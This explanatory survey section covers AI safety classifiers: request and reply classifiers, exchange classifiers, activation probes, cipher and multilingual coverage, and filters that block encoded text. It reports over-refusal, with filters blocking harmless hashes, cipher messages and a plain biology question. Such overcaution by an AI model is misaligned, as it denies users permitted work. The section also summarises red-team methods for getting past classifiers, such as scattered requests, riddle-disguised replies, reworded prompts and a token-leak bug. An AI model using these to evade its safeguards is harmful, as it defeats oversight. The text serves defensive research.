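### Separate checks on the request and the reply

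Anthropic's first system used one classifier for requests and another for replies. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules allow explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote harmful and harmless examples for each rule, and the researchers then translated, paraphrased and otherwise transformed them. They also trained the request classifier to block any attempt to set up a code that would make the reply unreadable without the request.

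On a random sample of prompts that people had written to attack the system, the attack success rate was about 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The starting rate was low because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Even a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the prompts. Together, the classifiers stopped about 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is the fairest summary of their effect.

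That version was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by just 0.38 percentage points and cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. This is better evidence of generalization than most studies of safety training provide, because the 5,681 test attacks used techniques and transformations that the researchers had left out of the training data. The researchers had also removed attacks that didn't work on a model without safety training, so a failure to understand the request can't explain much of the result. But the 4.4% figure combines many kinds of attack, so it isn't a success rate for unfamiliar ciphers.

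Sharma and colleagues also found some support for safety-capability parity. Larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms, and larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. Training on more kinds of transformation generally helped.

Testers trying to break the first version used encodings, but the highest-scoring attacks mostly relied on other methods, such as rewording questions to sound harmless or getting the model to write very long answers that collected points from the automatic grader. None of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all the questions in a field. Anthropic later reported that one had been found through a bug bounty program.

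### Why read them together?

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past the separate classifiers by scattering a request through a longer text in pieces that looked harmless until the model put them together, or by having the model disguise its reply, for example as a riddle.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then keeps checking as the reply grows. It can catch a request scattered in pieces because the model often reassembles them in a form that resembles ciphers the classifier has learned to block. The exchange classifier needed no special training, since the researchers just gave their input classifier the reply as well.

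Two further changes reduced the computation needed. In the two-stage version, a small classifier screens every exchange and sends about 10% to a larger one. A high rate of false alarms is acceptable in the small classifier because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the final version, a probe does the screening and sends on about 5.5% of exchanges. The system then combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's. Fewer than 1 in 100 of these exchanges end in a refusal.

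The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per million attempts | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 100 | 0.073% |
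| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had about half as many weaknesses per attempt as the separate classifiers, but testers found too few weaknesses to rule out chance. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three newer systems, which had eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, gives stronger evidence of an improvement. If they were as easy to break as the first system, a difference this large would arise less than 5% of the time. Even this estimate is rough, because one tester's attempts tend to resemble each other and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

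Some of the improvement may also come from using a larger, more capable model than the old output classifier, rather than from reading both sides of the exchange together.

Anthropic says the final system reduced refusals of harmless queries by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the system of separate classifiers, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the reduction therefore came from other improvements, and the final system refused slightly more than the two versions before it. Its clearest advantage is that it uses less than a thirtieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier alone.

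#### How far do the tests go?

No participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Nor did any participant find one for the two-stage version that drew out about as much detail as an unprotected model gives. But experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty results are therefore weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists for the final system.

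The tests also cover only one area of harm, weapons, which suits this kind of classifier because the forbidden information is fairly specific and few ordinary users need it. The line might be harder to draw for scams or self-harm, where the same words occur in many legitimate conversations. The tests don't cover prompt injection, either.

Bugs in the surrounding software can make a good classifier ineffective. In the 2025 tests, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

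### Reading the model's activations

The probe in Anthropic's final system is much simpler than a language model. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h contains the activations from every layer at the current token, w contains the weights, b is a constant, and σ does the conversion. For an open model with 46 layers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

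During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word had less effect. They found that the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

A probe that runs throughout the reply could also use the late harm signal that Chua and colleagues found. The signal comes too late for the model to refuse, but the probe could still stop the reply.

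#### Do probes work on ciphers?

Research on the refusal direction has barely examined ciphers, but a few studies have tested probes on them. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes did little better than chance on ciphers the models couldn't read. After they fine-tuned the models to read new ciphers, the same probes reached an AUC of up to 0.99. This is close to what safety-capability parity requires, because the probes started working once the models could understand the text, which is also when a harmful request becomes dangerous.

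Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. A probe trained only on plain text detected harm in ciphers poorly. Adding even one family of ciphers to the training data helped a lot, including with ciphers the probe hadn't seen. The two studies' results may differ because of their training data. One of the datasets He and colleagues trained on consists of attacks that split up or disguise text, so some of their probes had already learned from unusual forms.

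In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the layer of Llama 3.3 70B where sentences and their translations had the most similar activations. The classifier was right 86.2% of the time over 53 languages and 73.1% of the time over 20 ciphers and encodings, although its training data covered only half of these. Enciphering an English sentence changed its activations much more than translating it did. Llama probably couldn't read some of the ciphers, so the 73.1% figure may include many requests it couldn't have answered anyway.

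Probes also make mistakes on plain text. He and colleagues found that existing probes often flag ordinary biology because they react to a few technical terms. Their own probe uses the eight most suspicious stretches of text rather than one or two. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught over a third more harmful exchanges than strong existing probes. However, a probe requires access to the model's activations, so a developer who builds on a commercial model usually needs a separate classifier.

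### How well do classifiers cover low-resource languages?

Most open classifiers are much worse in African languages than in English, even when they read the whole conversation. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers could tell when an AI assistant had broken a written policy. They based the conversations on questions from experts in six African countries and machine-translated them into ten African languages.

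The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Classifier | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Conversation and policy in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
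| DynaGuard (8B) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

Llama Guard's low score in English probably reflects its built-in categories, which don't match the policies in the test, so it is more useful to compare each classifier with its own English result. All but PolyGuard did worse in the African languages. GPT-OSS-Safeguard did best when the policy stayed in English. When the policy was translated too, the larger version's score fell far more than the smaller one's, so a bigger classifier isn't necessarily better at reading a particular language.

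*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested single requests in another set of ten African languages. Native speakers labeled the requests and reviewed the translations. Nearly half of the specialized classifiers had an F1 score of 53.1 or less. About half of the requests were harmful, so guessing would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the other classifiers tended to flag harmless ones. Commercial general-purpose models mostly did well, and an open one adapted to African languages scored 90.6.

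Part of the problem seems to be a lack of training data. When Azime and colleagues trained a model with only 270 million parameters on their own data, it became competitive with much larger classifiers.

Classifiers can also do worse on text that mixes languages. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 77 on MultiJail but 56 on a code-switching test. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-Safeguard fell from 80 to 63. PolyGuard rose from 78 to 81, so not every classifier does worse on mixed-language text.

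Wording can matter even more than language. In BabelSafe's own test, which covers mostly high-resource languages, Qwen3Guard's score fell from 61 to 8 when the researchers rewrote simple requests as professional or bureaucratic inquiries. The benchmark defines harm by national AI rules that Qwen3Guard wasn't trained to enforce, but the same rules applied to the simple requests.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open input classifier modeled on Anthropic's, covers 46 languages. Its developers included every language in both the harmful and the harmless training examples so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat a language itself as suspicious. They report an average F1 score of 90.9 for the smaller version, with false alarms on 4.3% of harmless prompts. But these figures come from seven benchmarks that are mainly in English, so they don't show how well the approach works in low-resource languages.

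### Blocking anything that looks encoded

A filter can also block encoded text without decoding it. A simple count of characters per token separates most encoded text from plain English, so the filter doesn't need a list of decoders and can work on new ciphers. But it can't distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones, and it doesn't catch riddles or reworded requests.

Blocking such text also affects people with legitimate reasons to use it. Anthropic advises Claude Sonnet 4.5 users to avoid it or explain what it is for. This includes git commit hashes, the long codes that programmers use to identify versions of their software. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* suggests that developers set their software to automatically resend blocked requests to the older Sonnet 4.

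Switching models doesn't always work. In April 2026, a filter paused Sweigart's chat with Claude Opus 4.6 over a harmless Caesar-cipher message. Sweigart switched to Sonnet 4, as the notice suggested, but didn't get an answer there either. This is a single case, so it can't show how often switching fails.

A low overall rate of false alarms can hide a high rate for particular users. Suppose 1 in 1,000 queries contains encoded text, and a filter blocks half of those and nothing else. This filter would refuse only 0.05% of all queries, the same rate as Anthropic's final system, but it would frustrate a programmer who often pastes in hashes. It could also interfere with the version of spotlighting that converts untrusted text to Base64 to protect against prompt injection.

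Strict filters can also block plain language. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026 triggered a switch to a less capable model. Fable 5 was answering the question normally by the time the article appeared.

Blocking unfamiliar text is harder to justify for languages than for codes. A programmer can often leave out a hash or explain it, but someone who speaks only Zulu has no other way to ask.
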